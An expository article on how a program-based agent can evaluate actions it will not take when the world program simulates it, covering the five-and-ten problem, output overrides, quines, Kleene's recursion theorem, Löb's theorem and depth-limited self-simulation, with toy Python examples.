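# Overriding a function's output inside a program that simulates that same function

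## Programs that choose, and the question of what else they could have returned

In decision theory, an agent chooses by working out what would happen under each available action and taking the one with the best result. An agent that is a computer program could try to do this by forcing its output to a chosen value, running a model of the world with that value in place, and reading off the payoff. This method goes wrong when the model contains a simulation of the same program. Forcing the program's output doesn't change the simulation, which still runs the original code, so the payoff is calculated for a world in which one program gives two different answers to the same question. Most of the tools for dealing with this problem come from logic and from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

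The problem arose in work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so they can imagine different inputs, compare the outputs and press the best button. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its choice is itself a fact about the world and it will make only one. More recently, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe.

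### An agent program and a world program

The simplest version of the problem leaves out learning and chance. An *agent program*, A, returns an action and is deterministic (the same code always gives the same result on the same input). A *world program*, U, runs A or refers to it in its own code, and returns a number, the payoff. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this set-up as two short Python functions. The agent has access to the source code of both, so nothing is uncertain.

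Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. This is the *five-and-ten problem*, and in code it is about as short as a problem can be:

```
def A():
    return 5

def U():
    return A()
```

U returns 5. A better agent program would have compared the two bills and returned 10. That comparison needs a value for each bill, including the one A never takes. But A's code logically guarantees that A returns 5, so asking what U would return if A returned 10 starts from a false premise. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the puzzle this way: a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, and we still need to explain how to construct the environment in which it takes another.

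Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had considered the same question for a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and must choose an output. "Run S" correctly describes what the algorithm will do, but it doesn't help the designer, who wants to know what S should be.

Two familiar ways of reading "if A returned 10" fail here. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So for the agent above, "if A returns 10, then U returns 10" is true, but so are "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, then U returns 1,000,000". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an agent whose whole code is "return Low", in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose an evaluator works through the payoffs from highest to lowest, looking for an option that provably yields each one. It can prove that this agent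 never returns Med, so it can also prove that if the agent returns Med, the payoff is 3. It may therefore recommend Med, although High has a higher payoff.

Probability does no better. The standard way to ask how likely an outcome is, given an action, is to divide the probability of both by the probability of the action. An agent that knows its own code gives probability zero to the action it will not take, and so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it ends up dividing by zero:

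P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10) = 0/0

One response is that no real machine can be quite certain of its own behaviour. Allowing for this uncertainty makes the division work, but the result can be useless. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray hits the hardware and makes A return 10, and that such a hit also does $20 of damage. Then the expected payoff given that A returns 10 is 10 − 20 = −10, against 5 for the other bill, so the agent still takes the $5. The calculation treats A's returning 10 as evidence of a cosmic ray hit, but the agent needs to know what returning 10 would cause. Soares and Fallenstein give examples along these lines, as do Demski and Garrabrant.

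Demski and Garrabrant also consider making the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns the results from experience. They think this helps in many cases, but it goes wrong when something in the world can predict the agent. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft that happens only as a rare random experiment may escape both prediction and punishment, so theft looks profitable, even though an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

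### Forcing the output

An *override* makes a function call return a chosen value, regardless of what its code would have computed. Programmers routinely use overrides to get a fixed answer from one part of a system while they test another. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of choice, does something similar on a diagram of causes. It cuts the links from everything that would normally determine the agent's action and sets the action directly. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) gives an exact definition for programs, in which an intervention sets certain variables to chosen values at the start and then runs the program while ignoring every attempt to write to those variables.

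With an override the what-if evaluator takes two lines:

```
def evaluate(a):
    run U, with its call to A forced to return a
    return the payoff
```

In the five-and-ten problem, evaluate(5) correctly gives 5 and evaluate(10) correctly gives 10. The evaluator no longer uses the false premise that A's code returns something it does not return. Instead, it runs a slightly edited program, which is as well-behaved as any other.

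A can even do this for itself, if it has a copy of U:

```
def A():
    if evaluate(10) > evaluate(5):
        return 10
    return 5
```

A calls the evaluator, the evaluator runs U, and U calls A. The forced call returns its value without running any of A's code, so the recursion stops there and A returns 10. The override is sufficient when the world calls A once and the agent never models itself.

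Forcing a value that would have come about anyway can still change the outcome if the value is in place too early. Ibeling and Icard describe two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf if he were in trouble, but not if the other were already helping. When Alf gets into trouble, each looks, sees nobody on the way, and sets out, so both end up helping. If "Bea is helping" is fixed as true from the start, Cam sees Bea and stays at home. This problem doesn't arise for a function like A, which takes no input and keeps no memory. Forcing A to return its usual value should leave the payoff unchanged, which makes a useful first check on an evaluator. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every intervention, whether the altered program halts with a given result. A world program of a few lines is no trouble in practice, but no evaluator can always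 give an answer for every U.

### A second run of the same code

Now let the world check on the agent before paying it:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    choice = A()
    if choice == prediction:
        return choice
    return 0
```

In the *matched bills* problem, the agent still picks 5 or 10, but it gets the money only if an earlier run of its code picked the same bill. The agent acts in the run that sets `choice`. The earlier run, which sets `prediction`, is an *inner simulation*, meaning a run of the agent program inside the world program or the agent's own deliberation.

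Take the agent whose code returns 5, and ask what would happen if it returned 10. Forcing the final call gives:

```
prediction = 5      (original code)
choice     = 10     (forced)
payoff     = 0
```

A runs twice here, and the override has changed only one of those runs. This *outer-only override* changes the agent's final output but leaves every inner simulation running on the original code. An *all-calls override* makes every run of the agent program, including the inner ones, return the chosen value, so both lines read 10 and the payoff is $10. The phrase "if A returned 10" does not specify which override is meant, so the $10 bill is worth nothing under the first reading and $10 under the second.

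The outer-only override appears in *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), in code for Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the agent will also take an open box holding $1,000. In the code, the predictor calls the agent's policy and fills the boxes, the policy runs again to make the decision, and then an extra line overwrites that decision. If the policy takes one box, changing the decision to both boxes yields $1,001,000, which no policy could earn without the override. The post compares the extra line to a cosmic ray that flips a bit at the moment of choice, which the predictor could not have foreseen.

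The all-calls kind of override is already implicit in Dai's view that, if S returned a different output, the most immediate consequence would be that every program calling S on that input would receive the new output. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described how to do this: replace every call to the agent with a constant, run the resulting program, and choose the constant that gives the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two.

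A program's code alone does not determine whether its decision should be treated as also controlling its copies. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as if its decision controlled both. They answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

An inner simulation can occur in two places, which cause different problems. In matched bills, it is in the world, as part of a predictor that need not run the agent's code line by line. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an accurate predictor as having a "twin" of the agent in its mind, and compares the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. An override that searches U for literal calls to A would miss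 a twin with a different design.

An agent can also run the simulation as part of its own deliberation. Suppose A uses the evaluator, and the evaluator runs a model of matched bills with an outer-only override. The model's first line calls A on its original code. That call restarts A's deliberation, which runs the model again, and so on without end. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* acknowledges this regress and suggests randomised policies as a practical solution. Other agents avoid it by proving things about their own code instead of running it, which has its own difficulties. A self-model affects the payoff only through what A returns, whereas a predictor's simulation affects it directly. An agent that reasons about itself can therefore take the wrong bill even in a world as simple as the five-and-ten problem.

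### The three problems side by side

One more example is useful, and it differs from matched bills by a single character. In *mismatched bills* the agent gets the money only if the simulation picked the other bill:

```
def U():
    prediction = A()
    choice = A()
    if choice != prediction:
        return choice
    return 0
```

Matched bills and mismatched bills are examples constructed to be small enough to check by hand. The closest example in the literature is a game in the LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, where an agent makes two choices and wins a prize if they match. The choices in that game belong to two separately named situations, so one program can choose differently in each, whereas the two calls in matched bills are identical.

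The payoff in the five-and-ten problem depends only on the program's final output, because the problem involves no simulation.

| Final output | Simulation's output | Five-and-ten | Matched bills | Mismatched bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A deterministic A with no input returns the same thing both times, so an actual run can only end in the top or bottom row. In mismatched bills, both of those rows pay nothing. No deterministic agent program can therefore get the $5 or the $10 in that column, but an outer-only override will assign one of them as the value of an action.

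### Fixed points and Löb's theorem

Two ideas from logic explain much of what happens when a program reasons about itself. A *fixed point* of a transformation is anything the transformation leaves unchanged, as doubling leaves zero unchanged. Here, the transformation takes a prediction of A's output and returns A's best response to it. In matched bills, the best response to a prediction of 5 is 5, and the best response to a prediction of 10 is 10. Both predictions are fixed points, and each comes true if the agent gives its best response, though one is worth twice as much as the other. In mismatched bills, the best response to 5 is 10 and the best response to 10 is 5, so there is no fixed point, and any prediction turns out false if the agent gives its best response. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this second case with a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately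 build the road differently.

Programs can be fixed points too. Kleene's recursion theorem, a fixed-point result, guarantees that any computable procedure can have access to its own source code. The best-known example is the *quine*, a program that outputs its own source code without reading it from outside.

Löb's theorem is about sentences that would be true if they were provable. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for the sentence "P has a proof in PA", which PA can express because proofs can be coded as numbers. Then:

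if PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "If P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the statement seems weak enough that PA should be able to prove it for every sentence P.

Levine's illustration has two programs, each of which cooperates with the other if and only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. PA can verify that if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate. This meets the theorem's condition, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. A program that has to halt can only search for proofs up to some length k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers this case with Critch's bounded form of the theorem, under which a sentence that is self-fulfilling in this way has a short enough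 proof once k passes a certain threshold.

The theorem can lead to bad outcomes as well as to cooperation. Demski and Garrabrant use it to show that a reasonable-looking agent in the plain five-and-ten problem, given enough time to search for proofs, will prove that taking the $10 bill would gain it nothing, and will take the $5 instead.

### What the evaluator has to do

The task is to build an evaluator that takes a world program, an agent program and an action, and returns a sensible value for every action, including those the agent will never take. One possible standard is the amount a program hard-coded to return that action would earn. In the five-and-ten problem and in matched bills, a program that always returns 5 earns 5, and one that always returns 10 earns 10. Both programs earn nothing in mismatched bills.

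Demski and Garrabrant are wary of this standard because it is easy to apply from outside. Someone who swaps one agent program for another has already divided the world into an agent and the place where it goes, and they think making that division is most of the task. An agent in the middle of its own run first needs a copy of its own source code. It then has to find its copies inside U for itself, and the code it must reason about includes the evaluator it is using to do so.

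## How a program obtains and runs a copy of itself

An agent program could get its source code by opening the file that contains it. This works on an ordinary computer if the agent finds the right file, but the abstract machines of computability theory have no files to open. A quine instead computes its own text, without needing anything from outside. Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* prohibits a quine from printing the contents of its own file or using the language's tools for inspecting a running program.

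### A program that contains its own text

At first this looks impossible. A program that quoted its whole text would have to quote the quotation as well, and the quotation inside that, without end. A quine avoids the regress by storing only part of its text and computing the rest. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a page of course notes, gives this example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
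print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a quoted template for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the quotation itself belongs. (Inside the quotation, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) In the second line, the Python expression `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, which produces the complete two-line program. The template never has to contain itself, because it has only the two-character gap where the copy will go.

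An agent needs its text in memory, not on the screen. A small change to the quine gives an agent program for matched bills that holds its own source code and then picks the $10 bill:

```
def A():
    s = 'def A():\n    s = %r\n    me = s %% s\n    return 10'
    me = s % s
    return 10
```

When A runs, the variable `me` holds the text of all four lines, including the line that computes `me`. A doesn't use this text, but another agent could search it, prove things about it, or run it in an interpreter.

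A program can also infer its own source code instead of having the text built in. In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, Chandra, Liu and colleagues describe a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that repeatedly guesses its own source code. Its early guesses are almost certainly wrong, but they are evidence about the program that made them, and by observing enough of them the program eventually infers its code. The rest of the theory assumes that the program has an exact copy of itself, which a quine has from the start.

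### Kleene's theorem and its proof

The same trick works for any task, not just printing. Stephen Kleene published the general result in 1938, in a short paper on notation for ordinal numbers. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that he stated it without announcing it and proved it completely in the last two lines of a section. The theorem has two usual forms.

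The self-description form concerns a program T that takes two inputs, a program text and an ordinary input w. For every such T, there is a program R such that, for every w,

R(w) behaves like T(R, w).

So R does whatever T would do given the text of R as input. "Behaves like" covers every outcome, so if T runs forever on that input, R does too.

For the fixed-point form, number all the programs and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. Let f be any computable function that turns each program number into a program number. Then there is an e such that

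φₑ = φ_f(e).

The programs e and f(e) can have quite different texts. The theorem guarantees only that, on each input, they either give the same output or both run forever.

Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, credits the fixed-point form to Hartley Rogers and notes that some authors also call it the recursion theorem. Ohio State University's *What is the Recursion Theorem?* uses that name and reserves "second recursion theorem" for the self-description form. The two forms are interchangeable, since each follows from the other in a couple of lines, as in the Open Logic Project's *The Fixed-Point Theorem*. Given f, let T(r, w) compute f(r) and run the resulting program on w. The self-description form then supplies an R that behaves like f(R). In the other direction, given T, let f(r) be the text of a program that takes w and runs T(r, w). A fixed point R of this f behaves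 like f(R), which runs T(R, w).

It remains to prove one of them. The proof of the self-description form needs three definitions:

```
diag(p)  =  the text of the program "on input w, run p on (p, w)"
L(x, w)  =  run T on (diag(x), w)
R        =  diag(L)
```

The function diag takes the text of a two-input program and writes a one-input program, in which the original text is permanently in place as the first input. L takes a text x, applies diag to it, and hands the result to T. R is what comes out when diag is applied to L itself. Now run R on any input w:

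```
R(w)  =  L(L, w)            by the definition of diag
      =  T(diag(L), w)      by the definition of L
      =  T(R, w)            because R is diag(L)
```

The Python quine has the same structure as this proof, with the template in the role of L and `s % s` in the role of diag.

The function diag writes a program without running it, so it always finishes. R therefore has its own complete text after a finite number of steps, whatever T is. What R does next depends on T, and the theorem does not guarantee that T halts.

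Fenner also proves that a single program can carry out the conversion from T to R. A designer can therefore write an agent as if a variable `me` were already available, and let a compiler add the quine.

### Two programs that contain each other's code

A what-if evaluator needs the world program as well as the agent program. In matched bills, U runs A, so U has to contain A's code or a way to get it. To evaluate its options, A needs U's code too. The two programs can't each contain the other's full text, because A would have to be longer than U and U longer than A.

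The double recursion theorem, which Fenner adapts from Raymond Smullyan, removes this obstacle. Take any two tasks, T₁ and T₂, each of which expects two program texts and an ordinary input. Then there are programs R and S such that, for every w,

R(w) behaves like T₁(R, S, w), and S(w) behaves like T₂(R, S, w).

The proof uses two program-writing programs, E and F, instead of one:

```
E(M, N)  =  the text of "on input w, compute r = M(M, N) and s = N(M, N),
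            then run T1 on (r, s, w)"
F(M, N)  =  the same text with T2 in place of T1
R        =  E(E, F)
S        =  F(E, F)
```

When R runs, it computes r = E(E, F), which is R's own text, and s = F(E, F), which is the text of S. It then carries out T₁, which can use both texts. S computes the same two texts and carries out T₂.

For matched bills, T₁ is "choose a bill, given the agent program and the world program" and T₂ is "run the agent program twice and pay out if the answers match". The two cooperating programs in Levine's illustration of Löb's theorem can get each other's code in the same way. None of this machinery is visible in Python, because A and U can refer to each other by name.

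### Running the copy

Once A has its own code, the obvious way for it to find out what it will return is to run that code. Fenner sets two exercises about programs that do this. Translated to the two bills, one of them runs itself and returns the opposite:

```
def A():
    answer = run(me)
    if answer == 5:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Here `me` is the program's own text, which it gets by the quine method, and `run` executes a program text and returns its result. This program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem. The inner and outer runs have the same code and no input, so they would have to return the same value. But if the inner run returned 5, the outer run would return 10, and if the inner run returned 10, the outer run would return 5. The program can therefore return neither 5 nor 10, and it never halts because each run starts another and waits for it. This is not a paradox,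 since no run ever returns a value that could contradict another's.

The fixed-point form of the theorem also describes the self-opposing program. Let f turn any agent program into one that runs it and returns the other bill. The theorem guarantees that f has a fixed point, which is a program that behaves the same as its transform. A program that returns a bill can't be a fixed point, because its transform returns the other bill. The self-opposing program is a fixed point because neither it nor its transform ever returns. Mismatched bills therefore has a fixed point among programs, although it has none among predictions. An agent that has to pick up a bill can't use this program, because it never returns one.

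The other exercise is about a program that runs itself and returns the same answer:

```
def A():
    return run(me)
```

A never halts, even though an output of either 10 or 5 would be consistent, since the outer run would return whichever of the two the inner run returned. Suppose a run of A took n steps. It would contain a complete run of the same program, which also takes n steps, and at least one further step to start it. So n would have to be at least n + 1, which is impossible. This argument does not depend on what A does with the answer, so it applies to every deterministic program that takes no input and waits for a full run of itself, including the self-opposing program.

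For this exercise, Fenner has the reader assume that the program comes from the construction in the proof. The assumption is necessary because every program satisfies the equation "R behaves like R", including an agent that returns 10 and one that returns 5. Moschovakis gives a theorem that combines Kleene's second recursion theorem with his first, which is about functions defined in terms of their own values. In that setting, the computed solution is always the least defined one, which has a value only where the definition determines one. The definition "A returns whatever A returns" determines no value, so its solution has none.

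Predictions of 5 and 10 are both self-fulfilling in matched bills, and 10 is the better outcome. But an agent that simulated itself there and went along with the result would run forever without settling on either. An agent that simulated itself in mismatched bills, where no prediction is self-fulfilling, would also run forever. So a simulation's failure to finish doesn't show whether the problem has two consistent answers or none.

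Programs routinely call themselves successfully, but on smaller inputs. Fenner's example is a factorial program that, given n, runs its own code on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. The calls stop at 0. An agent that takes no input has no smaller input to run itself on. It can stop the inner simulation after a fixed number of steps, but the simulation may not have produced an answer by then.

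Nor does it help in general to inspect the code without running it. Let D be any program that reads an agent program's text and always halts with a prediction, 5 or 10. By Kleene's theorem there is an agent that runs D on its own text and returns the other bill:

```
def A():
    if D(me) == 5:
        return 10
    return 5
```

This agent does halt, and D is wrong about it. The argument is Fenner's proof that no program can decide whether another program accepts its input, with bills in place of acceptance. A D that always halts could still be right about most agents, or about all the agents anyone would want to build, but it cannot exactly simulate every agent. If mismatched bills used D as its predictor instead of a second run of A, this agent would collect $5 or $10 every time.

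### Having the code without having the answer

The programs above have their complete source code but cannot determine what they return. In *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb Axiom*, Kavvos (2021) builds a programming language around this difference between a program's code and its value. In ordinary recursion, a function uses its own values at a finite number of points where, hopefully, they are already available. In what Kavvos calls intensional recursion, it gets a full copy of its own source code. A program can evaluate code to get its value, but the evaluation may never finish. For example, one short term in the language evaluates its own code and so reduces to itself forever.

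Moschovakis draws the same distinction between machines that receive a function's code and machines that can only query its values. A machine of the second kind submits an input and waits, possibly forever, for the answer. A theorem of Myhill and Shepherdson, which Moschovakis proves using Kleene's theorem, limits how much access to the code can add. Suppose a procedure reads a program's code, but its result depends only on which function the program computes. Then a machine with access only to the function's values can get the same result, provided that it can follow several lines of computation at once. The theorem covers the question "What does this program return?" because the answer depends only on the function. The code may contain a shortcut to the answer in a particular case, but no shortcut works for every program.

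Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the distinction in their functional decision theory, where an agent evaluates an action by setting a variable that stands for the output of its own decision function. The variable is part of the agent's model of the world, and its name includes a description of that model. They argue that this self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the function's value without knowing that value, and Kleene's theorem shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. In a footnote, they caution against confusing the variable, which the agent manipulates, with the action that the calculation eventually produces.

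This claim is correct, but Kleene's theorem supports only part of the argument, by showing that a finite model can include a complete description of itself. The other part, that a variable can stand for an unknown value, needs no theorem, since anyone can write x for 6288 + 1048 before doing the addition. For matched bills, the model could have a single variable for A's output, and the agent could set that variable to 10 and read off a payoff of $10 without running A. The endless regress begins only if the agent tries to find the variable's value by running A.

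The theorem also applies to tasks that never finish, so it doesn't establish that the agent's own calculation will halt. Nor does it specify what else in the model should change when the variable changes. In the matched bills model, someone has to decide that `prediction` and `choice` both depend on the one variable. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a graph of these dependencies is given, and they call working them out from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

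Having its own code also doesn't help a program much in recognising copies written differently. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to prove that no program can reduce every program to the shortest one that does the same job, which would allow copies to be compared in that form. Suppose some program could list infinitely many programs, each the shortest that does its job. Then a program R could go through the list until it reached a program longer than R itself, and imitate that program. R would do the same job with a shorter text, so the listed program was not the shortest.

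A further limit is that an agent can have its own code in memory without knowing that the code is its own. Well-known proofs show that an idealised machine capable of logic, arithmetic and self-reflection cannot know which program represents its own knowledge. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, observes that these proofs always assume the machine knows its own factivity, meaning it knows that whatever it knows is true. Alexander drops this assumption and constructs a machine that does know its own code. This suggests that an agent that reasons about itself can know which program it is if it gives up a general guarantee that its conclusions are correct. Löb's theorem concerns a similar guarantee for proofs, and Kavvos shows that it is closely related to Kleene's recursion theorem. If □A means "code for an A" instead of "A has a proof", the recursion theorem takes the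 form of Löb's rule, which goes from □A → A to A.

### A fixed name or an argument

A programmer can make an agent refer to itself in several ways. The agent can carry its own text, as a quine does. It can use a fixed name, so that the code of A contains a call to `A`. Or it can receive itself as an argument, so that the caller determines what "self" refers to. These methods all give the same result when nothing is changed, but their results differ once there is an override.

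To see this in a program that halts, give the agent a number n. At n = 0 it returns 5, and at any higher n it runs itself at n − 1 and copies the answer. With a fixed name, this is:

```
def A(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 5
    return A(n - 1)
```

With the self as an argument, it is:

```
def A(self, n):
    if n == 0:
        return 5
    return self(self, n - 1)
```

The expression `self(self, n - 1)` passes a function to itself as an input, just as diag does with a program. The Open Logic Project uses the same self-application to derive Curry's combinator, a standard way to write recursive functions in languages where functions have no names.

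Now make a changed agent, B, that returns 10 at n = 0 and otherwise leaves everything to A's code. With a fixed name, B(n) calls A(n) whenever n is above 0. With the self as an argument, B(self, n) calls A(self, n), and so passes the changed agent along. At n = 1 the results are:

```
fixed name:         B(1)     →  A(1)     →  A(0)     →  5
self as argument:   B(B, 1)  →  A(B, 1)  →  B(B, 0)  →  10
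```

The change to the agent is the same in both versions, which differ only in how the agent refers to itself. With a fixed name, A's code calls A again and the change is lost. With the self as an argument, A's code calls whatever it received as `self`, which is B. Suppose matched bills makes its prediction by running the agent at n = 0 and takes the agent's choice from a run at n = 1. The original A earns $5 in both versions. With a fixed name, the prediction for B is 10 but B chooses 5, so it earns nothing. With the self as an argument, the prediction and the choice are both 10, and B earns $10.

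Object-oriented programming has long depended on this behaviour. A class can inherit code from a parent class and replace some of its methods, and when the inherited code calls one of those methods through `self`, it gets the replacement. Cook and Palsberg (1990), in *A Denotational Semantics of Inheritance and its Correctness*, gave a mathematical account of inheritance centred on self-reference, which they analysed with fixed points. They conclude that the mechanism applies to any kind of recursive definition, which would include an agent program that calls itself. Mosses (2024), in *Towards Verification of a Denotational Semantics of Inheritance*, checked their definitions and lemmas in the proof assistant Agda. The check revealed some minor issues in the definitions, and once these were fixed, Agda accepted every step of the proofs.

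The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* passes the self in as an argument because, as its author explains in a comment, the approach needs a reference to the self that can change, whereas the original five-and-ten agent had a static one. The author adds that code running as part of a larger agent would receive a reference to the larger agent, not to itself. The definition of A(self, n) doesn't require `self` to be A, so if the caller passes a different program, whatever the agent works out about `self` is true of that program.

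A quined copy cannot go wrong in this way, because it is always the text of the original program. For the same reason, changing the agent from outside doesn't change the copy. If U makes its prediction by running such a copy, forcing the agent's final output is an outer-only override. With a fixed name, whether an override also affects the inner calls depends on the language. Python looks up the name `A` each time it reaches a call, so reassigning the name redirects the inner calls too. If a compiler has already replaced the name with the original code, reassigning it has no effect on those calls.

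## Changing the final output while the simulation runs on

The outer-only override is the easiest kind to apply because it doesn't require finding the inner simulations. Fixing the variable that holds the agent's choice produces this kind of override under the standard definition of an intervention on a program.

### Fixing a variable and ignoring the writes

Ibeling and Icard define an intervention as setting certain variables at the start and then ignoring every write to them. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* describes how to edit a program to do this. Before each original instruction, the edited program checks whether the current memory cell belongs to a fixed variable. If it does, the program continues as it otherwise would, but leaves the cell's value unchanged.

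Take matched bills with the agent that returns 5, and fix `choice` at 10:

```
choice = 10               set by the intervention
prediction = A()   →  5   A runs and the write succeeds
choice = A()       →  5   A runs and the program ignores the write
payoff             →  0   10 does not match 5
```

The intervention only discards what the second call to A returns. The call still runs, and A is unchanged. Forcing the call itself, as the evaluator did earlier, skips that run of A and gives the same payoff. The first call is unaffected because it writes to a different variable, `prediction`, and nothing in U copies `choice` into it.

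Icard also counts one variable in a program as a direct cause of another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, can change the second. By this test, `prediction` and `choice` are both direct causes of the payoff, and neither is a direct cause of the other. They agree on every actual run because the same code computes both.

The effect of an intervention therefore depends on how the programmer wrote U. Suppose the second line of matched bills were `choice = prediction` instead of another call to A. Every agent program would still earn the same amount. But if we fix `prediction` at 10 for the agent that returns 5, the new version pays $10 and the old version pays nothing. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, call two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same results when nobody intervenes, and equivalent if they give the same results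 under every intervention. The two versions of matched bills are only weakly equivalent, so a complete list of what U pays each agent program would not be enough to work out what an evaluator will report.

### The best response to a simulated output

To use this override in its own deliberation, the agent needs a value for the output of the inner simulation. Call that value p. Once p is in place, the payoff depends only on p and on the forced final output a, and the agent's best response is

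D(p) = the action a that maximises payoff(a, p).

For each value of p, the evaluator gives these scores:

| Problem | p | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | D(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched bills | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Matched bills | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatched bills | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatched bills | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulation runs the same code as the agent, and the agent returns D(p). A correct self-model therefore has to satisfy

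p = D(p).

These solutions are the fixed points described earlier, two for matched bills and none for mismatched bills. With matched bills, an agent whose self-model gives p = 5 expects $5 and gets $5, so it has no evidence of a mistake. Its score of 0 for the $10 bill is misleading, but the agent never tests that score because it never takes the bill.

With two actions, there are four possible functions D: always give 5, always give 10, return p unchanged, or swap the two bills. The first two have one fixed point each, the third has two, and the fourth has none. In the five-and-ten problem, D always gives 10 because the payoff doesn't depend on p. An outer-only override is harmless there, provided that the agent only uses p in this way. D returns p unchanged in matched bills and swaps the bills in mismatched bills.

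Philosophers have studied the same dependence outside programs. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, call it Decision Dependence: what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. "Self-reinforcing" fits matched bills, and "self-frustrating" fits mismatched ones.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a related result by Bell and colleagues (2021) about agents that learn the value of each action from experience. They showed that when rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy, these agents can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if it is a best response to the prediction that the agent will follow it, which is the condition p = D(p) again. Always taking the $5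 bill in matched bills is ratifiable, so the result does not exclude it. In mismatched bills neither fixed choice is ratifiable, so an agent of this kind could not settle on either.

The best-known problem related to mismatched bills is based on a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. In the problem, the man will die in whichever city he chooses. The article *Death in Damascus* describes an agent that starts with a 0.01% chance of going to Aleppo and doesn't revise this figure while it deliberates. The agent concludes that Aleppo is 99.99% likely to be safe and goes there, but its actual chance of survival is zero.

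The error can cost money. Suppose that, as part of the same decision, the agent can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if it survives. It calculates that the ticket is worth almost $11, so it buys. Afterwards it realises that the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent, which leaves the seller 99 cents better off. An agent that does revise its self-model avoids this error, but unless it can randomise, it reverses its decision forever. When it notices that it is inclined to flee, it concludes that Aleppo is fatal and decides to stay. Then it notices that it is inclined to stay, and decides to flee again.

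### Stopping the simulation at a fixed depth

An agent that gets p by running its own code in full never halts. The simplest remedy is to number the levels of simulation and have the lowest level return a default without simulating anything:

```
def A(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 5
    p = A(n - 1)
    if payoff(10, p) > payoff(5, p):
        return 10
    return 5
```

Each level runs the level below it, uses the result as p, and returns D(p). The output at depth n is therefore the default with D applied to it n times. This program always halts, and its output is:

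| Depth | Matched, default 5 | Matched, default 10 | Mismatched, default 5 | Mismatched, default 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

In matched bills, D returns whatever it receives, so the default at the bottom level passes unchanged to the top, however many levels of simulation there are. If a designer sets the default to 10, the agent will collect $10, but the designer has made the choice and the agent's deliberation has added nothing. If U later paid $20 for a match on the $5 bill, the agent would still take the $10 bill.

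In mismatched bills, the answer alternates as the simulation depth increases. Greater depth doesn't improve the self-model, because p differs from the agent's output at every depth above zero. The agent's earnings depend on how deeply U runs the simulation that produces the prediction. If the prediction and the choice both come from depth 4, they match and the agent gets nothing. If the prediction comes from depth 3 and the choice from depth 4, they differ, and an agent with a default of 5 gets $5. The agent earns money whenever one depth is odd and the other is even.

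Limiting the depth works well when D gives the same answer for every p. In the five-and-ten problem with a default of 5, the agent returns 10 at every depth from 1 onwards. Its self-model is wrong at depth 1, where p is still the default, and correct at every greater depth.

The program above runs the level below once and reuses the result for both bills, so depth 20 takes 21 runs in total. An evaluator that starts a new simulation for each bill gets the same answer, but the number of runs doubles at each level, so depth 20 takes 2²¹ − 1 runs, or more than two million.

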